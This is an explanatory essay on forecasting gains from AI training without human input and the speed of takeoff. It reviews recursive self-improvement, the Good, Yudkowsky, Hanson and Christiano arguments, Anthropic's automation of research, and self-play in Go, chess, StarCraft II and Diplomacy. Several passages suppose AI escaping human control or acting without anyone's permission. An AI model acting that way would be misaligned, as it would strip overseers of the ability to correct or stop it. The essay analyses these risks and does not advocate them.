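# Predicting the gains from AI training without human input, and the speed of takeoff

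## What it means to take people out of training, and what is being forecast

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude gets its abilities from training. A program runs text or exercises through a neural network, measures how well the network did, and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it so that it does slightly better next time. People have done much of the work this process needs, including writing the text, marking the answers, picking the exercises and deciding which training methods to try. Over the past decade, researchers have handed more and more of that work to machines, which can produce far more exercises and marks than any workforce could. Some forecasters expect that AI that trains and designs AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, while others expect this to take decades, if it happens at all.

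A company can take people out of the work of training an AI and still have them supervise the training. Machines can write and grade every exercise while staff watch the results and keep the power to stop it.

### Making a language model

Most current forecasts concern large language models, which take in text and produce text. A developer starts with pretraining, in which it collects trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and trains the network to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. Training reduces the average error, called the loss. People don't have to label the text at this stage, because it already contains the token the network is trying to predict.

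A pretrained model continues documents well but follows instructions much less reliably. Developers therefore usually train it on a smaller set of answers that people wrote for this purpose, and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times and receives a grade for each attempt. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Because the model is no longer copying people, it can find solutions that appear nowhere in its training text.

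The hard part is getting the grades. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network to reproduce those preferences and grade later answers. Grades are easier to get in mathematics and programming, where they can come from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is right. A proof checker is a verifier, and so are the rules of Go, which determine who won.

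Leading laboratories have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when that shift began. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the faster progress but doesn't prove it, because the laboratories were changing many other things at the same time.

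### The four things people supply

People contribute to training in four ways: they provide examples, grade outputs, choose tasks, and make research decisions. Developers can remove any one of these without removing the others.

Examples from people were the first human input that developers removed from training, at least in board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and from games against itself, without any human games.

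In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human grades with a language model's. The model compares pairs of answers against a short list of written principles. People wrote the principles, and in the original work they still judged which answers were more helpful, while the model judged only which were less harmful.

Choosing tasks is harder to automate, because a system that sets its own exercises may set useless ones. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, one language model both invents short programming puzzles and solves them, and a program checks its work by running the code. To discourage useless puzzles, the model gets no reward for inventing one that it always or never solves. It gets the largest reward for a puzzle that it solves only occasionally, which keeps the exercises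 near the edge of its ability.

Research decisions cover what to investigate, how to test it and what to make of the result. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which agents (versions of Claude that can run code and work unattended for hours) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

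Self-training is training in which the system, not people, produces the examples, problems or grades it learns from. Self-play is the kind in which a model learns by competing with, or setting problems for, a copy of itself or a partner model. A claim that such training uses "no human data" may apply only to the last stage. AlphaZero started from random play, but the Absolute Zero Reasoner started from a language model pretrained on an enormous quantity of human writing, and only its last stage of training went without human contributions.

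### The training loop and the research loop

AlphaZero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner both run a training loop in which the system repeatedly produces data, receives grades and updates itself, while the learning method stays fixed. The system gets better, but nothing in the loop makes the loop run faster. A strong Go network needs as much computing per move as a weak one of the same size, and skill at Go doesn't help in writing a better training program.

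Gains per round may well shrink, too. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Reinforcement learning uses the differences in score between attempts. The variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. So the loop needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Self-play in a game provides them, since the opponent improves in step with the player. In most other fields, a person or a system has to find them.

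In the research loop, AI systems improve the methods used to build the next AI systems. They might find a more efficient learning algorithm or write faster code for the chips. The next generation is then more capable, including at finding further improvements, so the output of the process feeds back into its speed.

In a made-up example, the first generation takes 12 months to build, and each generation does research 25% faster than the one before, so its successor takes only four fifths as long. The intervals are then 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and they never add up to more than 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. On paper, an unlimited series of generations fits into five years, though in practice something would run out first. But if the easy improvements are made first, and each generation therefore needs 50% more research than the last, the intervals grow by a fifth each time (1.5/1.25 = 1.2),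 to 14.4 months and then 17.3. Progress then slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Much of the dispute about takeoff is over which effect is larger, the increase in research speed or the increase in the research needed.

The strong version of this loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The companies do not agree on what the term covers. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Others count any use of AI to help improve models, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune. On the looser definition, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated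 Press, it has been going on for years, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

It also matters how much of the loop people have to leave. Anthropic's staff still choose the research problems, and a sceptic can argue that this is the part that matters. Favaro and Clark reply that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, they argue, each researcher will steer far more work than before. That seems right, but if 5% of the work stays at human speed, the whole cannot go more than twenty times faster, however fast the rest becomes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly warns that, in the company's own laboratory, the tasks that are hardest to automate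 will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power may also limit progress.

### Kaplan's dates, and how far removal has gone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, people will have to decide whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. Landymore recounted the interview in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*. Kaplan thought that an intelligence explosion might follow, with great benefits or a loss of control. He meant systems that learn without human intervention and make large advances on earlier ones. This differs from the common practice of distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one and the smaller model mostly catches up with the larger one.

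Kaplan's forecast is about when a choice will come up, and it leaves open what people will choose and how fast things would move afterwards. He also conceded that progress might stall, though he thought it unlikely. Landymore is suspicious of all such forecasts because predictions of doom are also a kind of advertising for the companies that make them. That is a fair reason to discount the tone, but less of a reason to ignore the dates, since people outside the companies can check them against how much of the work machines are doing.

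Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task by how much of it AI does, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

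Fortune reported that by September 2026 Claude was leading (in the level 4 sense) 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, still under human supervision. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### The quantities in a forecast

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, this is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Training a network with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

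Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods, relative to some earlier starting point. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ operations using that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵. A research loop can therefore raise effective compute by finding better methods, without adding chips.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives performance as a function of computing power, data or model size. Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 paper that made such laws famous. It found that the loss of a language model falls as a power of compute,

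*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^α,

where *C* is the training compute, *C*₀ is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.05, provided that the developer balances the size of the model against the amount of text. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Many later fits add a constant term *E*, so that *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α. The constant is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but does not pass, however much computing power the developer adds.

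Takeoff is the transition from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a gradual one takes years or decades.

### Three questions that forecasts run together

**Can anyone predict the gain from one training run?** This is the easiest of the three questions to answer. The developer fixes the method, the data and the measure of success, does several small runs, fits a curve to the results and uses it to predict the result of a large run. Within weeks or months of starting the large run, the developer finds out whether the forecast was right. Even a good forecast of this kind is narrow, because a developer can know that the loss will be 2.1 rather than 2.3 without knowing whether the model will be able to find a flaw in a legal contract.

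**Can anyone predict the date at which AI passes people in a given field?** Predicting a date requires defining what counts as passing people, since AI may pass the average professional years before it passes the best in the world. It also requires estimating how much money, computing power and attention companies will devote to the field. In practice, according to Epoch AI, forecasters mostly extend trends in past data. These trends tend to track whatever is easy to measure. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extends effective compute to the level of an automated AI researcher, but no measurement shows how much effective compute that level requires.

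Another popular trend line tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By Anthropic's figures, this length doubled every seven months at first and has lately doubled about every four, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in early 2026. Each rate fits part of the record, but extending them for another year gives different forecasts, 96 hours at the recent rate and about 39 at the older one. The tasks used to measure this also leave out much of what researchers do, such as running five projects at once without a clear criterion of success.

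The speed of the whole process depends on how much each advance in AI speeds up research, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how long it takes to get chips and run experiments. Even a perfect scaling law would not predict it, because such a law describes a fixed method and the research loop changes the method. The most direct evidence comes from measurements inside the companies, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the pace in one year does not determine the pace in the next. Favaro and Clark describe three possibilities: the present trend may flatten out, which they think unlikely; it may continue with people setting the direction; or AI may come to build its successors alone.

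The date when AI overtakes human researchers and the speed of its progress afterward can also vary independently. AI might overtake them in 2028 but take twenty years to get far beyond them because it lacks chips or good ideas, or it might overtake them only in 2045 and get that far ahead in six months.

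## Arguments from history and analogy for a fast or a gradual takeoff

People argued about the speed of takeoff for decades before anyone could measure an AI system doing research. They reasoned from precedents such as the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy and the spread of electric power. Much of the dispute is about which differences between these precedents and AI matter.

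### Good's argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later retellings drop this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

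The first steps of the argument are hard to fault, because a machine that beats people at everything intellectual is by definition better at designing machines. But getting from better machines to an explosion takes another premise, since the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might take much longer to design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of this premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each increase led to one only half as large, the increases would soon shrink to almost nothing.

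Good also compared the machine with any single person, but large teams design computer chips and AI models. A machine could surpass the best engineer alive and still fall short of ten thousand engineers with different specialities, unless there were enough computing power to run many copies of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Good's condition was instead too strict, because a machine far short of ultraintelligence might be able to start an intelligence explosion.

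In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good predicts that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This counts against his sense of timing but is little evidence about how fast things would move once such a machine existed. He was right about one technical matter, the importance of "vast artificial neural circuitry".

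### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky turns Good's claim into a question about a quantity. He introduces this quantity with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

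If *k* is below 1, an initial improvement of one unit grows to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

The total is 2 at *k* = 0.5 and 10 at *k* = 0.9. At *k* = 1 or above, it grows without limit. A small change in *k* near 1 can therefore make a very large difference to the total.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Rounds of self-improvement would likewise be shorter for an AI that could improve itself by rewriting software than for one that had to wait for new chip factories.

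Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because easy discoveries run out and each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if *w* units of thinking produce an improvement of ln(*w*), then 1,000 units produce an improvement of 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the result to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the second outcome, *k* is slightly above 1, and AI grows at a steady exponential rate, as the world economy has. In the third, *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

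Yudkowsky expects the third. No measurement of *k* for an AI existed in 2013, so he argues mainly from the evolution of the human brain.

### Human and chimpanzee brains

Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that if intelligence had met steeply diminishing returns, each successive gain should have taken evolution far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size. Natural selection keeps lucky mutations and cannot plan ahead. He reasons that if it still made steady progress, researchers who become smarter with each success should make accelerating progress.

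Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking with a smaller brain, and additional thinking were worth little to the animal, its descendants' brains would shrink and save the energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the effect. The fossil record can't be used to estimate *k*.

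He also raises a serious objection himself. Chimpanzees mostly can't pass on what they discover, while people can talk and write, so human knowledge accumulates across populations and centuries. That one change may explain much of the gap between what chimpanzees can do and what humans can do, such as landing on the Moon. A species can make this change only once, and an AI trained on human writing starts with the benefit of it.

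Yudkowsky answers that people may have gone only a small part of the way in sharing skills and knowledge. Nobody can copy a skill directly between brains, but an AI could copy itself, skills included, thousands of times. The printing press also brought large gains long after speech and writing existed. This is a good answer to the claim that all such thresholds are in the past, but it gives little reason to expect the next one just when AI starts to do research. Yudkowsky also accepts that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

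Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to the comparison on different grounds. He argues that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, so it is not surprising that their ability to do science, a side effect, changed abruptly. But AI developers try to make every system useful, and an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would already reflect years of work on usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows what is possible, because a modest number of genetic changes turned an animal suited to an ape's life into one that could also do nuclear physics, whatever evolution was selecting for.

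In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Recent language models fit Christiano's account better, because companies found paying uses for successive generations. This record doesn't rule out a later jump of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Many small innovations in many firms

The economist Robin Hanson was Yudkowsky's first major opponent. The two debated the question at length in late 2008, and later disagreed over the lessons of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-trained Go program. Hanson thinks that technical ability comes from many small innovations, made in many firms that buy from and copy one another, so a single team would rarely get far ahead through one insight. He points out that people have often found sets of tools that can improve each other, but that the resulting bursts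 of progress usually end quickly.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, even a spectacular improvement to one of a tractor's thousands of parts usually makes the whole tractor only a little better, and repeating the improvement brings smaller and smaller gains. Similarly, personal computers doubled in power for the price every couple of years, yet people writing documents on them barely noticed.

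Yudkowsky also summarizes Hanson's argument from growth as he understands it, though Hanson had not confirmed the summary. The argument is that the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and its growth has been roughly exponential for decades. So *k* must be only slightly above 1, and there is no obvious reason for this to change when silicon replaces neurons. Yudkowsky replies that human brains stayed the same throughout. Farming, science and computers let people do more with their brains, but nobody could use the proceeds to make those brains larger or faster, as an AI could with its own. This is a real difference between the cases, but we can't infer from it how large *k* would become.

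Using a 1998 model in which machines can do skilled human work, Hanson also predicted rapid growth, with the world economy doubling somewhere between every month and every year. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about whether one project would leave everyone else behind or the whole economy would speed up together.

A single company might also produce small innovations quickly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, describes AI research much as Hanson might, as a laborious search for modest gains in network design, training data and software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that these gains together make a laboratory's computing power about four times as effective each year. But the essay predicts that leading laboratories will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated staff, all of whom could join the search.

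If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times the staff would bring ten times the yearly improvement. The essay calls this unlikely, since people may already be finding most of the practical improvements. It suggests the rate might instead double, or rise by only a fifth. Hanson may therefore be right about where progress comes from but wrong about its speed, which depends on how many small gains remain and how fast a company can test them.

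### Christiano's test

Christiano argued for gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, roughly its recent pace, the world economy doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth.

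Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff is that a weaker version of a powerful technology is easier to build and would have almost as large an effect. Somebody would therefore build the weaker version first, and the economy would already be changing rapidly when the stronger version arrived. He applies the same reasoning to AI research. He argues that before any AI is excellent at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it and will speed up progress by a smaller amount. He thinks the history of technology supports this view well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

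Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first, but argues that they might precede the stronger ones by only a month, or an hour. A reactor with *k* = 0.999 is built almost exactly like one with *k* = 1.001, but a chain reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second until something stops it. Christiano's argument depends mostly on his second premise, which can fail wherever abilities feed back on themselves.

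A takeoff that counts as gradual on this test can still be very steep. Suppose what people produce without AI stays at 100 units a year, while AI output starts at 1.6 units and grows 2.9-fold each year.

| Year | Output of AI | Total output |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.6 | 101.6 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 104.6 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 113.5 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 139.0 |
| 4 | 113.2 | 213.2 |
| 5 | 328.2 | 428.2 |

Total output doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though AI goes from under 2% of the economy to about three quarters of it in those five years. If AI's output tripled each year instead, total output would grow from 101.2 to 200 over the first four years, just short of doubling. It would then double in a single year for the first time, as AI went from 100 units to 300, so the takeoff would count as fast.

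In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano uses the same threefold boundary and raises his probability of a fast takeoff from the 30% he gave in 2018 to between 40% and 50%. He places almost all of that probability close to the boundary and gives the really abrupt scenarios less than 10%. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of gradual progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is dangerous to ski down. It discusses a forecast from a formal growth model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

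AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has applied the test to the past, scaling the two periods so that an eight-year doubling should precede a two-year one, and so on. World output appears to have failed the test between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely also at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but at no other time, including the Industrial Revolution. This mildly supports Christiano's view, although estimates of prehistoric output are rough and none of these accelerations involved machines that could do research.

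### How often technologies have jumped

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts also checked how often progress on particular technologies had leapt ahead of its trend. It extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early each advance had arrived. For example, if the longest bridge had been getting longer by two metres a year, a new one that beat the record by 60 metres would represent about 30 years of progress at once. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years, large if it was worth at least 100, and robust if it clearly broke with the past trend.

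*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked at 21 cases and 38 related trends. Twenty of the trends contained at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 contained a large one. There were 88 jumps in total, 39 of them large. Far fewer were clear breaks, with ten events causing large, robust jumps and another five causing moderate ones.

These numbers can't be read as the odds of a jump in AI, because the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this probably skewed the collection heavily towards large jumps. AI Impacts (2015) therefore offers the count as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

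*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, compared with the 32% of trends in which AI Impacts found large, robust jumps. It also considers the possibility that only a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave four, or 8%.

Sudden jumps are therefore uncommon, but common enough that nobody should dismiss one in AI out of hand. The study measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. Even a modest improvement can equal a hundred years of progress on a trend that has barely moved for centuries, while on a fast-moving trend only an enormous one can. AI has been moving fast, so a change could transform the world within a year without counting as a large jump. None of the technologies in the study designed its own successor, so their history is weak evidence about the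 research loop.

### The slowness of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case for gradual change in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and adopting those products, and argue that the later stages go only as fast as people and institutions can change. Their main precedent is electric power, from which factories gained little for nearly forty years, until owners rearranged buildings and production lines to suit it. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still change almost everything, as electricity eventually did.

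This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for the research loop, because an AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for customers or regulators, as Anthropic has done with Claude. AI's abilities could therefore grow much faster than its use in the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many abilities themselves depend on use. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to learn from real roads over years of cautious expansion. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts rapid automation of research, but it also allows that robots may need data from the physical world that automated researchers cannot gather.

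Yudkowsky shares much of this pessimism about bureaucracies but reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI becomes powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, similarly objects to defining takeoff by economic growth, because he thinks AI will probably bring the world to a point of no return before growth speeds up. If so, Christiano's test could detect a takeoff too late to be useful, and normal economic growth would be poor evidence that takeoff was still far away.

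### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the very idea of a self-improving system and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. He compares a closed system that feeds on its own output to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound loops until it becomes a howl. AI agents working together are typically copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. To keep improving, they need varied input and a signal that distinguishes good work from bad. Verifiers provide such a signal in mathematics and programming, but Salvaggio doubts that success in those fields demonstrates the other abilities a system would need to improve itself.

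A believer in fast takeoff can answer that the word does not matter. Yudkowsky answered a similar argument in 2013, which defined self-improvement as growth in the complexity of an isolated program and then proved that this growth is only logarithmic in time. He replied that a useful AI need not be isolated. It might write a successor, design a better chip factory or earn money to rent more computers, and any of these would count as self-improvement if the result were a system better at solving problems.

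Unlike the feedback loop in a howling loudspeaker, AI research also takes in information from outside the loop. An agent with an idea for a training method can train a small network with it and measure the loss on text the network has never seen. A bad idea gets a bad score, however much the agent's copies like it. The developer can also give the copies different problems and data to work from.

This addresses the comparison to a closed loop, but supplying good signals remains a practical problem. A low loss shows that a method works, but not which question to investigate next or when to give up on a line of research. Salvaggio points to an experiment in which agents persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. One can fairly call this a weakness of current models that later ones may overcome. People still supply much of the signal, as they did when they wrote the scoring rubric for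 Anthropic's April 2026 trial.

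## Fields where systems trained without human examples passed people

The rules of a board game determine who won, so nobody has to write a scoring rubric. Programs that learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone passed the best players within days or hours of starting training, and some people took this as a preview of a fast takeoff. Developers kept human examples in the training for StarCraft II, Diplomacy and mathematics, and their reasons help show how far the board-game results apply to other fields.

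### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs began by copying the moves of human experts. One of them beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and trained without any human games.

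Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability *P* for each possible move and a value *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches 1,600 possible continuations. At each step of a continuation, the search picks the move with the largest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average *v* of the positions that the move has led to so far, and *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The search therefore begins with the moves to which the network gives high probabilities, but drops them if they lead to bad positions.

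The search ends up trying some moves far more often than others, and these frequencies give a new set of probabilities, π. They are usually better than the network's own, because they take account of what happens next. The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

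plus a small term that discourages very large numbers inside the network. The first part moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to strong positions and tries it 60% of the time. Training raises the 10% towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead.

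The network thus always learns from a stronger player, which is the same network combined with a search. DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, the network scored 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it.

### What DeepMind gained by dropping human games

AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the system's strength to not being constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

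To compare self-training with copying people, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. The copying network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-trained program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. This shows that practice beats copying, but not that a human starting point does harm, because the copying network never practised.

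AlphaGo Master allows a fairer comparison because it used the same kind of network, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some features that people had designed. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days without human games, beat Master 89 games to 11, although the designed features may account for part of the difference.

Programs that started from human games were the first to pass people at Go. One of them, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero then extended the machines' lead. AlphaGo Lee had an Elo rating of 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, so most of the improvement came before the step that removed human games. Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of two changes that people made to the network design. Using a type of network borrowed from image recognition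 added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned about "ladders", long chains of captures that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

### Chess and shogi

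Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) showed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the method also worked for chess and shogi. They removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and used almost the same settings for all three games. The resulting program, AlphaZero, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after eight.

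After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It lost 24 of 1,200 games that began from popular human openings. In shogi, it played 100 games against Elmo, winning 90, losing eight and drawing two. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by being more selective about which positions it examined.

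### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. At each step a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why a program can't easily find good strategies by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to take, by chance, the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile.

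DeepMind therefore trained its agent, AlphaStar, on recordings of human games first. This alone made it better than 84% of human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, AlphaStar lost reward when its play differed greatly from human play, and it sometimes earned reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

Ordinary self-play has another weakness in StarCraft II. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that only learns to beat its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies without improving overall. DeepMind instead trained a league of twelve agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. After 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each agent, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official server, which is an extremely strong result but a weaker one than beating the world's best players.

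In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human games mattered. The agent rated 1,540 with all the uses of human data, and 936 when it only copied people. Learning without human data, a method that had mastered chess in hours, produced an agent rated 149, well below the 418 of the easiest computer opponent included with the game. These runs were short and used one map, so more computing power might have narrowed the gap.

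### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and make alliances they are free to break. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that learned without human games, through a loop much like AlphaZero's. DORA played a version in which players cannot talk but still have to coordinate their moves.

DORA became superhuman at a two-player variant of Diplomacy, even though a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA playing with six agents trained on human games did worse than they did.

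DORA had apparently learned conventions that worked among its own copies but not among players who learned from people. Similarly, drivers who practise only with one another can learn to keep left or to keep right, and either works, but a driver who has learned one will do badly among people who follow the other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports the same problem in an earlier agent, which self-play made stronger among other self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitated people.

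Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that, in a finite game between two players with opposed interests, certain self-play methods will reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, given enough computing power. When players have to cooperate, even unlimited computing power does not guarantee that self-play will produce an agent that plays well with people. The two versions of Diplomacy share a map and almost all their rules, so the number of players is probably why DORA passed people in the two-player version but not the other.

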